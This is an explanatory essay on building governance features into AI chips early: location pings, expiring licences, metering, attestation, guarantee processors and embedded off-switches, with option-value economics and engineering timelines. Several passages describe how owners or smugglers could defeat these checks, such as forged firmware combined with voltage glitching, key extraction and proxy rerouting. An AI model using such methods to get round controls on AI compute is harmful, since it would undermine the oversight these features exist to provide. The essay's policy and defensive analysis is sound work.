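# The option value of building governance features into AI chips before they are needed

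## What chip governance features are and why some want them built early

A governance feature is a function in an AI chip, or in the hardware around it, that helps someone other than the chip's owner verify or limit how the owner uses the chip. Many writers call it a hardware-enabled mechanism, or HEM. Some features would let a regulator check roughly where a chip is. Others would stop a chip from working when its owner breaks a rule, or let a company prove to a foreign government how much computing it used to train a model. No US law yet requires any of them, but Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where their chips are.

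The question is whether chipmakers and governments should pay for such features now, before a treaty or a crisis calls for them. Supporters argue that engineers need years to design the features and get them into enough chips, so a government that waits for an emergency will not have them in time. They say building early has option value, which is the worth of being able to act later, whether or not anyone ever does. Opponents answer that the features cost money and weaken security from the day they ship, and that it is dangerous to create a power to switch off other people's computers because it might prove useful.

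The chips in question are AI accelerators, processors specialised for the arithmetic behind large AI models. Training a model mostly involves multiplying very large grids of numbers, and an accelerator carries out thousands of those multiplications at once. Developers link thousands of accelerators in a data centre for one big training run. Few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators on the market, and most designers outsource manufacturing to TSMC in Taiwan, which as of 2023 made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Regulators look to chips largely because of this concentration. A rule that binds a few chip designers reaches most of the world's AI hardware, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS),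 a Washington think tank, concluded in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that a small number of allied countries could coordinate to get governance features into all cutting-edge AI chips.

### What the features do

Location verification shows roughly where a chip is. In the version CNAS describes in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a trusted server sends the chip a short message (a "ping") and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, such a reply rules out mainland China. The method gives only a maximum distance from the server, and it does not show what the chip is computing.

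An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip must hold to keep working fully. The manufacturer or a regulator renews it at intervals. If nobody renews it, the chip slows down or stops. Because licences expire by default, they would work even on a chip that has gone missing in a country inspectors can't enter.

Metering counts the operations a chip performs, which shows how much computing its owner has done. When the meter is combined with a licence for a set number of operations, the chip throttles itself once it has used them up. Engineers call this combination offline licensing because the chip does not need a constant connection to anyone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing as a future tool for cases where the risks of AI development warrant it or where governments deal with less trusted actors.

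Workload attestation is a signed statement from the chip about a job, such as how much computation a training run used or which dataset it drew on. A sealed region of the chip, called a Trusted Execution Environment, produces the statement, so the owner cannot falsify it and the verifier does not have to see the owner's code or data.

CNAS also describes a cap on how fast a chip can communicate with chips outside a fixed group. Exported chips would still work for ordinary tasks, but buyers could not combine them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

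### Keeping the owner from cheating

Because these features run on hardware owned by the people they constrain, they depend on a root of trust, the small part of a chip whose correct behaviour every other security check relies on. It typically holds a secret key installed at the factory, and when the chip starts up it checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. CNAS proposed a hardened security module that would also block the chip unless its firmware is current and, where required, its licence is valid. The firmware must be current because someone will eventually find a flaw in it, and an owner who wants to cheat would otherwise keep the flawed version.

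In remote attestation, the chip signs a report of its identity and the software it runs, and a distant party checks the signature. Without this step, any computer near the server could answer a location ping in the chip's place.

An owner with a good laboratory can also open the chip and search for the key. A chip is tamper-evident if this leaves traces that an inspector can find. CNAS considers tamper evidence sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally. Where they cannot, the chip would have to resist the attack.

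Weaker versions of these tools are already in daily use. The iPhone uses them to block unauthorised applications, Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use them to combat cheating. Their makers generally did not design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, and hardening them would probably take years.

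### Three uses

The most immediate use is export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but once a chip has left the exporter, officials have no reliable way to learn who holds it. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. Location checks could have flagged the move, and an expiring licence could have made the chips useless soon after they arrived. CNAS also hopes such features would let the US government replace blanket restrictions with narrower ones.

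Chip governance features could also support domestic rules for AI developers. An October 2023 executive order, since revoked, required American developers to report training runs that used more than a set amount of computation. Metering and attestation could provide evidence for such reports that does not depend on the company's word.

Chip governance features could also help verify an international limit or pause on AI development. Each government would need proof that its rival was complying, but would have little reason to trust a report signed with a key that the rival's companies control. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) raises one remedy, which is to require cryptographic agreement among several parties so that no single government controls a chip's off-switch.

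Chip governance features are already in demand for export control but not yet for a treaty, so the case for building them early for a treaty depends mostly on option value.

### The case for building early

In January 2024, CNAS argued that work on the mechanisms had to begin at once. Developing and deploying them would most likely take years, and the need for effective controls could become acute within several years if AI capabilities kept growing at the pace of 2022 and 2023. After a mandate had put the features into the most powerful chips, they "need not be used immediately", but governments could respond quickly to a new threat.

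The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default, applied the same separation to a worldwide halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its Technical Governance Team uses "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world halt AI development on demand. The team argues that people who disagree about whether to halt should still agree to build it. In its later *Summary* of the paper, MIRI adds a second reason to act soon. Control through chips looks promising because the supply chain is so narrow, and would look much less promising if the chain expanded first.

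The capacity to halt AI development has less appeal for people who do not want a halt than MIRI suggests. MIRI's favoured scenario is an Off Switch that leads into a Halt, so MIRI evidently expects the capacity to be used. Anyone who thinks a halt would be a mistake has a reason to oppose the capacity too, if having it makes a halt more likely.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), also at MIRI, reach a similar conclusion in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They list the interventions that a halt might require and grade how ready each one is. They give hardware-enabled features their lowest grade, and conclude that the technology for a halt "must be developed before it is needed". They give their highest grade to tracking chip shipments and periodically inspecting data centres. The more a halt could rely on those measures, the less chip features would add.

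By July 2026, staff at AI companies were making the argument themselves. The Next Web reported the launch of their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and by September Fortune (2026) put the number of signatories above 1,300. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, that society "may need the option to buy time", and that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that the world would need "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called ensuring that the option exists "obviously good" in a comment collected by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee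 Open Letter*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that frontier development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and Anthropic cited its own research on AI systems that help to build their successors. But a tally from the launch, quoted by Mowshowitz, put the signatories at only about 4 percent of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10 percent at Anthropic. OpenAI's endorsement is also hardly independent, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement never mentions chips, and its phrase "technical and governance tools" also covers audits, inspections and reporting duties. It is therefore good evidence that people close to the technology want the option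 to pace development, but much weaker evidence that they want that option built into chips.

### The case against

Chipmakers, trade associations and cybersecurity specialists have led the opposition. Their security objection matters most for early building, because it applies as soon as a feature ships. Nvidia, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in switch is a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and notes that its processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar tracking and city traffic systems. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, adds that American government and military systems use the same chips, so an attacker who cracked the location feature might learn where those systems are. Older chips would also keep their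 flaws after the rules and designs had changed. If a feature is built years before it is needed, attackers have those years to study it.

Both critics cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read users' communications. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that mechanism in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip. But CNAS compares Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that protects iPhone users' privacy, and argues that whether a governance feature turns out like one or the other depends on its design.

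Governance features differ in how much control they give outsiders over a chip. A location ping that the owner knows about gives no access to the owner's data and cannot stop the chip. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies to Nvidia that the bill expressly disclaims any requirement for a kill switch. An operating licence, by contrast, lets someone other than the owner stop the chip. Critics also doubt that lawmakers would stop at location checks, since the Senate's version of the bill orders a study of ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips.

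The civil-liberties objection concerns who holds that power. The Center for Data Innovation, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), warned that users at home and abroad would fear that the United States could unilaterally shut down their computing clusters, and that American officials would be outraged if a foreign government tried the same with products used in the United States. Supporters concede part of this. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand international governmental authority, but they expect that regulating dangerous AI after its release would take far more invasive measures. MIRI's team rates the risk of lasting bad government under its own preferred scenario as moderate and the other risks there as low.

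Other critics doubt that the features would work. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that smugglers can reroute location pings through proxy networks, and that a chip in Singapore might serve an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. The rerouting argument is weak if the pings are timed, because a detour only adds delay, which makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key. The Singapore argument is much stronger, because a chip's location does not reveal who is using it.

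The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement the bill's measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's account and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judge that location verification is affordable, though not cheap, and would produce leads on smugglers, but that it has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

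The remaining objection is commercial. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expects the features to require extra components, more power and some processing overhead, and notes that even a slight loss of performance adds up across a large cluster. Buyers who dislike the cost or distrust the features could turn to Chinese suppliers. Supporters of building the features early also have reason to worry about this, since each lost customer reduces the share of the world's AI hardware that could have them.

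## How to value a feature that may never be used

Economists first worked out option value for land. Analysts advising on whether to develop a wilderness would estimate the average benefit of each choice and recommend the one with the higher average. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that this method goes wrong when development is irreversible and the planner will know more later. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year.

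Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets the argument out in two periods. A planner can develop a tract of land now, permanently, or leave it and decide again in the second period, when the uncertainty has gone. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that in the second period development will be worth 10 and preservation either 0 or 16, with even odds. Preservation averages 8, so a planner who works with averages develops the land. But a planner who has left the land alone can choose after the news arrives, and gets 10 in one case and 16 in the other, an average of 13. The option value is the difference of 3, which is the most first-period income the planner should give up to keep the land undeveloped. In general it equals

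E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

where D and P are the second-period values of development and preservation, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The result is never negative, because choosing after the news is at least as good as choosing before it. It also holds for a planner with no dislike of risk.

*Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, applied the same reasoning to business. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gave the standard example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with even odds. At 10 percent interest, building today is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the option to wait adds $86. Fisher proved that this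 is formally the same quantity as the option value of the wilderness. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), by Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, showed that it can be large enough that an investor does best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

### Waiting and building each keep something open

For chips, this seems to favor waiting. A government that waits keeps its money, and its engineers can design for the treaty that diplomats actually sign. If the engineers build a feature to count training operations now and the treaty limits something else, most of the work is wasted.

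Supporters of early building value a different option, the ability to act when the need comes, which waiting can destroy. In the wilderness example, doing nothing keeps both choices open, but with pollution, doing nothing is often the harder choice to reverse, because a government can lift a control it regrets but can't bring back a dead ecosystem. Chips involve both kinds of irreversibility. Money spent on a feature is gone, and a flaw in a shipped chip may stay there. But a government also can't easily add secure hardware to chips already in data centres, and it can't recover the years it lost by waiting.

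The chance to build may expire if, as MIRI fears, chip production spreads beyond today's few suppliers. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the most demanding features would take about as long to develop and deploy as that window lasts. Pindyck's equivalent is a mineral lease about to run out. An investor has less reason to wait when less time remains and when delay costs more. Even in the widget example, investing now is better if the factory costs less than $642, because the revenue lost by waiting then outweighs the value of the news.

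For waiting to have option value, there must also be a chance to learn, which the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis lists as a third condition alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Governments will learn some of what they need to know about chips this way, such as how dangerous AI becomes and whether rival powers want a treaty. Whether engineers can make a feature that withstands a skilled attacker, and at what cost, is closer to what Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, calls technical uncertainty, which only investing in the project can resolve. A government that waits can therefore learn a good deal about whether it needs the feature, but much less about whether the feature would work and what it would cost.

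### When building takes years

A long construction time, taken alone, is a reason to demand more from a project before starting it, which supporters of early building might not expect. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) analyzes a factory that costs $6 million and takes at least six years to build, because the owner can usefully spend no more than $1 million a year. In the paper's main example, if construction were instant, the owner should build once a finished factory would be worth $8.6 million. With the six-year minimum, the threshold rises to about $11 million, nearly twice the present value of the spending. The threshold is higher because the factory earns nothing until it is complete.

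Uncertainty can hasten investment when it is costly to be unprepared. In *Investment Lags* (1996), Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange modelled a firm that needs time to build and can abandon the project if prices turn out badly. More uncertainty makes both very high and very low prices more likely. A firm that has started building can abandon the project if prices are low, but a firm that is still waiting can't build in time to benefit if they are high.

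In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000) found something similar for a firm, such as an electric utility, that must meet uncertain demand and pays for every shortage. When a new plant took one year to build, more uncertainty led the utility to postpone it. When a plant took eight years, uncertainty mattered far less, and for plausible values it led the utility to build slightly earlier and on a smaller scale. In *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, Maoz (2008) reworked the 1996 model and found that, even with long lags, uncertainty encourages investment only up to a point, then discourages it.

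A government considering chip features is more like the utility than the widget maker, since it worries mainly about a shortage at the wrong moment. The lags are also comparable. Ansari cites an estimate that the features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. But the utility will eventually need its plant because demand is growing, while a treaty may never come. None of these models can be used to determine whether the need is likely enough to justify the expense. To judge that, a government has to combine the probabilities and the costs in one calculation.

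### The build-now rule

Take a government that can start work on a feature today or hold off until some warning persuades it. Starting today is the better choice if

p × q × u × V > C + H

where

- p is the chance that the need arises, for example that the major powers agree to limit AI training and have to verify the limit;
- q is the gain in the chance of being ready if work starts now and not at the warning (if an early start gives a 60 percent chance of being ready and a late start 10 percent, q is 0.5);
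- u is the chance that the feature then works, that governments use it, and that it beats the substitutes;
- V is the loss averted if all of that happens;
- C is the extra cost of building now, so a government that would build at the warning anyway counts only the difference;
- H is the expected harm from the feature's existence, including security flaws, lock-in and abuse.

The chances multiply because a failure at any step eliminates the benefit. Each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so q is the gain in readiness in futures where the need arises. It is close to zero if the need comes too soon for even an early start to help, or if the warning leaves plenty of time to build.

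As an illustration with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, let p be 0.2, q 0.5, u 0.3 and V $1 trillion. Multiplying p by q gives a 0.1 chance that the need arises and the early start is what makes the government ready. Multiplying that by u gives 0.03, and multiplying by V gives $30 billion. If C and H together come to $5 billion, building now comes out $25 billion ahead. With everything else fixed, building now would break even at a p of about 3 percent ($5 billion divided by 0.5 × 0.3 × $1,000 billion). Someone who thinks a treaty very unlikely could therefore still favour building the feature, which is the main point of the option-value argument.

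But the conclusion depends heavily on u and H. Setting u at 0.3 is not especially pessimistic, since that is roughly the result of a two-in-three chance that the feature works, the same chance that it is used if it works, and the same chance that it beats the substitutes if it is used. Even odds at each step would give 0.125. The table keeps q at 0.5 and V at $1 trillion.

| u | Expected benefit if p is 0.2 | Break-even p if C + H is $5 billion | Break-even p if C + H is $20 billion |
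|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $30 billion | 3% | 13% |
| 0.1 | $10 billion | 10% | 40% |
| 0.03 | $3 billion | 33% | none: even a certain need would not justify building |

The lower rows are worth taking seriously. Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to deployment and found that the ones a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering, are the least mature.

A small probability of harm is enough for H to cancel the whole benefit. If the feature created a 3 percent chance of an abuse that cost $1 trillion, that source alone would add $30 billion to H. Anyone who would pay for a 3 percent chance of averting a disaster has to give the same weight to a 3 percent chance of causing one.

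The rule also applies to a government, or to society as a whole, rather than to a chipmaker, which bears much of C and would capture very little of V. A chipmaker that expects a mandate but does not know its terms has a further reason to hold back. Stokey (2016), in *Wait and See*, modelled firms that are unsure about future policy and found that their best response always includes some delay. Chipmakers' reluctance to build governance features unprompted is therefore weak evidence about whether they are worth building.

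### Problems with the rule

Nobody knows V or p. Majd and Pindyck concede that an investor may find it difficult or impossible to estimate accurately even what a finished factory is worth, and a factory, unlike a governance feature, makes something with a price. Solving for the break-even p helps a little, because a government then only has to judge whether the chance of a treaty is above or below 3 percent.

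Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, studies an investor who cannot assign probabilities and instead plans for the least favourable ones that seem possible. If the payoff is a lump sum, this caution alone makes the investor act sooner, and so does a construction lag if the payoff is likely to grow in the meantime. But enough of both together makes it best to invest later than the standard rule implies, because the investor has to apply the pessimistic assumption over the whole construction period. This doesn't imply that governments should wait, because Delaney's investor risks only a missed profit by staying out, while a government that stays out can still suffer the disaster. The government therefore has two bad cases to plan for, one where the feature sits unused and one where the crisis comes and nothing is ready,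 and caution alone doesn't determine which is worse.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, largely avoids estimating p. Its 2026 report on the AI employees' open letter recommends steps that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks prove unlikely. Under the rule, this means keeping C and H so low that p hardly matters.

A very large V creates the opposite problem. If a supporter counts human extinction as the loss and sets V at $1,000 trillion, with the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the break-even p drops to about 0.003 percent and almost any feature passes. But if stakes that large belong in V, they also belong in H, because a system for shutting down other people's computers might help a dictatorship make itself permanent, which could be a loss on a similar scale. V then cancels out, and the comparison is between p × q × u and the chance that the feature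 causes such a loss. Enormous stakes are a good reason to do something about AI risk, but they don't show that chip features are the right response.

The rule also treats p as fixed, but building the feature may change it. IFP notes from the history of nuclear arms control that governments often need to be able to verify an agreement before they will enter it. If so, the feature makes a treaty more likely, and the rule undercounts the benefit. In the illustrative case, where the chance of being ready is 60 percent after an early start and 10 percent after a late one, the expected benefit rises from $30 billion to $48 billion if the feature raises the chance of a treaty from 20 to 30 percent. However, someone who thinks the treaty would be a mistake should count the additional chance as a harm. Building the feature also makes abuse more likely, since a government that already has an off-switch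 in every chip can misuse it with much less effort than one that would have to build it first.

Governments can't spend the money they put into chip features on anything else, so a project can pass the rule and still be a poor use of the budget. Ansari lists several substitutes that are already deployable, including cloud providers' billing records, power monitoring, and software that recognises AI training from a computer's activity. That software has reached 95 percent accuracy, though researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. IFP adds meters attached to data centres and investment in resilience, such as stronger cyber and biological defences, which could raise the level of AI risk at which a slowdown becomes necessary. Better substitutes lower u, and better resilience lowers p. Expertise may be even scarcer than money, since by what IFP calls optimistic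 measures barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification.

Finally, a government can build a feature in stages and decide at each one whether to continue. Majd and Pindyck treat a long project as a chain of options, in which each payment buys the right to make the next one. Suppose, again for illustration, that p is 0.2, q is 0.5 and V is $1 trillion as before, but that experts give the feature a one-in-ten chance of being good (u of 0.4) and otherwise expect it to be useless. On average u is 0.04, so the expected benefit is $4 billion, less than the $5 billion cost of building the feature. Now suppose a $100 million prototype would reveal which case is true. The government would go ahead only if the feature proved good, with a one-in-ten chance of gaining $35 billion after the cost of building it, so the prototype is worth about $3.4 billion on average after its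 own cost. This works only if the prototype settles the question and testing does not use up the time that made an early start worthwhile.

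## How long the engineering takes, from design to shipped chip

Starting early on a governance feature is worth little if engineers could finish it after a warning that it will be needed. Published estimates of the time they need run from a few months to about eight years, mostly because they cover different projects. Adding a licence check to the firmware of an existing Nvidia chip might take months, while designing a new chip that can withstand attacks by a hostile government, and then making enough of them to matter, might take most of a decade.

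### From threat model to server

Engineers begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack the feature and with what resources. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid fees or reporting duties to attack mainly the firmware. Well-funded criminal groups could also disturb a chip's voltage or read its secrets from its power use, with equipment that anyone can buy. Governments could cut chips open and rewire them, but probably not thousands of them, so Ansari worries more about a government planting a flaw during design or manufacturing. Defending against each attacker takes different hardware, so engineers can't settle much of the design until someone decides which attackers matter.

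The architecture comes next and determines what the feature can observe and stop. Engineers then write the detailed design and simulate it to find mistakes, a step called verification. For a governance feature, they also have to show that no useful computation can bypass it.

The factory then prepares masks, the stencils used to print the circuit, and makes the first samples, known as first silicon. This takes months, and a mistake in the circuit can mean making new masks and waiting again. Engineers test the samples, and outside specialists should try to break the feature. Some of this testing can start early. For example, CNAS proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the hardware security of chips already on sale. Volume production and installation in servers follow. Engineers can write much of the firmware in parallel with these steps.

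A treaty would add a step, because rival governments would want proof that the factory built the published design and nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an unsolved research problem.

Chipmakers rarely disclose how long each stage takes. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that Nvidia does not publicise its design timelines, and pass on a figure of three years from design to rollout for a major architectural change. In 2024 Nvidia said it would release a new generation of data-centre chips every year. If both figures hold, a feature that needs a new architecture and starts in December 2026 would arrive in late 2029, too late for the 2027 and 2028 chips. A small, self-contained feature could be added to a design already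 under way, but once that chip's masks are made, the feature has to wait for the next generation or ship as firmware.

### Firmware on chips already sold

Firmware is the quickest route because it needs no new hardware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a minimal version of offline licensing that runs in firmware. Each licence is a small signed file that identifies one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a chip's work. When the chip starts, the firmware looks for a licence with the regulator's signature, the right chip number and a higher serial number than any it has used before. It records the serial number so that the owner can't reuse the licence, then counts down the cycles as the chip works. When the cycles run out, the chip stops until it receives another licence. Petrie's example licence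 grants 10^15 cycles, which would last about six days at two billion cycles a second.

The chip must already be able to reject unsigned firmware, reject older versions, and store data where the owner can't change it. Nvidia's public description of the H100, an accelerator from 2022, suggests the H100 can do all three. Petrie did not know how much of the protected memory is free, and guessed tens or hundreds of bits. If 100 bits were free and each licence used one, a chip with a five-year life would need licences that last at least 18 days, so a regulator who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long for its licence to expire.

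The owner also has to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a legal duty, or a condition of the warranty and of future purchases, with a signed report from the chip as proof. That should work on cloud companies that want more chips, but not on smugglers. The other weakness is physical attack. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who replace the firmware and then disturb the voltage exactly when the chip checks the signature, so that an unprotected chip accepts the forged firmware. Petrie argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

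Location checks can use the same route. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), also from IAPS, includes timed location checks among the methods that could be in place in about a year. The checks give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, so Avellar suggests using them as a first alarm, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

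Neither firmware licensing nor location checks show what a chip is computing, which a treaty on AI training would probably need to know.

### Hardware around the chip

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is the best-known proposal for adding hardware around a chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip and a small second processor, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can check them against a set of rules and sign a statement that the owner has complied. If someone tampers with the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the secret keys and can also blow fuses to ruin the chip. The rules are in firmware, and changing them could require signatures from several governments.

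If a treaty capped the number of operations a developer may use to train one model, Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processors would count the operations on their own chips and attach the count to any data they send. The receiving processor would keep a separate entry for every chip whose work contributed, because a single running total would count some work twice. For example, if one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 and sends its result back, the first chip would add 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the true total is 3,000. For a million chips, the list of entries takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

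A developer could still stop a run just under the cap, save the model and load it into another run as if it were outside data. Petrie and Aarne propose a delay of months before a chip can use unexplained data. With a cap of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 this way would take more than two years.

Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would give the best security but take the longest. To save time, Petrie and Aarne would put it in the network card, which connects each accelerator to the wider data centre. Operators can already fit these cards from other manufacturers. Encryption there would also use less computing power. They roughly estimate that encrypting the traffic leaving a server would take about 0.5 percent of an H100's computing power, compared with 3 percent for traffic over the faster links between neighbouring chips and 11 percent for traffic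 to the chip's own memory. They guess that buyers would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent, or 5 percent if regulations required it, so encrypting memory traffic looks too expensive unless dedicated circuits greatly reduce the computing power it needs.

Adding hardware around a chip would also help with accelerators in countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest models. But an owner who wants to hide chips will not offer them for refitting, and an attacker can separate an add-on from a chip more easily than a circuit built into it. Large cloud companies would also have to replace network hardware and software that they built for themselves. Baker and colleagues agree that external devices may be the best way to make existing chips verifiable, but add that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

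### New silicon

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also by James Petrie, proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" across a new chip. Each block does a minor but necessary piece of the chip's ordinary work, such as routing data, and stops when its allowance runs out. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the regulator to sign. The number is new each time, so an old licence cannot be reused. The block stores only the public key that checks the signature, so it holds no secret for an attacker to extract. To bypass the limit, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them.

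Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or only 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add defences against voltage glitches and power measurement, but blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5 percent.

Fitting the blocks into the chip is harder. Engineers have to place them where the circuit has time to spare and audit the layout to confirm that every path through the chip depends on several of them. The public key is also part of the circuit, so nobody can change it later. Anyone who stole the matching private key could license every chip that relies on it, so the proposal suggests a different key for each batch.

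Petrie wrote in 2025 that these blocks could protect the next generation of accelerators. That is probably too optimistic on a yearly release cycle, because the next generation's design is largely complete by the time the current one ships. Adding the blocks to new chips also does not protect chips already in service, and the blocks have no information about what the chip is computing.

### What the estimates rest on

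| Source | What the estimate covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie | Licensing through firmware | 3 months to a proof of concept, 6 to a robust version, deployment within 12 at best |
| Avellar | Timed location checks | About 1 year |
| Petrie and Aarne | Tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres | 1 to 3 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | Changes to all leading chip designs | 1 to 4 years |
| CNAS | Adequate hardware security in AI chips | 18 months to 4 years |
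| Petrie and Aarne | Changed chips displacing older ones in frontier development | 3.7 to 7.9 years in total |
| Ansari | Development and wide deployment of the most critical features | 6 to more than 8 years in total |

The estimates for new hardware agree mostly because they rest on one group's judgement, and none of them comes from a chipmaker. Onni Aarne was the lead author of the CNAS report and then wrote *Technical Options* with Petrie. Ansari's total is the CNAS range plus four years for deployment, which comes to exactly 5.5 to 8 years.

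CNAS based its estimate on the view that current AI chips already have much of what they need, and that moderate effort could close most of the gaps. The main exception is protection against physical tampering. Extending an existing security module is a smaller job than a major architectural change, which could explain why CNAS's lower figure of 18 months is half the three years that Petrie and Aarne cite for such a change. But the 18 months assumes that leading firms are already working on the problem. Petrie and Aarne's longer range is also counted from when the manufacturer begins work, so if chipmakers wait for a law, the time it takes to pass one must be added.

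Petrie's firmware estimate is also rough, because the details of Nvidia's chips are not public. Nvidia's addition of cryptocurrency mining limits to its products in 2021 supports the estimate, and Petrie considers licensing easier than limiting mining because the firmware does not have to work out what the chip is being used for.

Barnett and colleagues give both hardware-enabled mechanisms and hardware-based location tracking a low readiness grade, which means that not even a working prototype exists. Ansari rates software location checks as near-term, needing engineering but no basic research, and says that only a version with strong tamper resistance still needs R&D. Ansari's rating is more useful, because governments could have the software version soon. On-chip metering, FlexHEG and off-switches are in Ansari's "requires R&D" group, for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. A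 requirement that several governments cryptographically approve a training run ranks lower still, as speculative. These are one researcher's ratings based on public sources, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along in private.

### The prototype record

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a memo from August 2024, predicted that a consolidated research effort could produce "compelling prototypes" of FlexHEG chips by the end of 2025, a date that has now passed. The target was level 7 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, which means a prototype demonstrated in realistic conditions. The memo rated the components between levels 2 and 6.

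In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned one existing prototype, which measures a chip's power use from outside. Power use can help identify the type of work a chip is doing, but the prototype is far from a sealed enclosure with a processor that enforces rules. A year later, Ansari reported that nobody had fabricated the FlexHEG architecture or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack.

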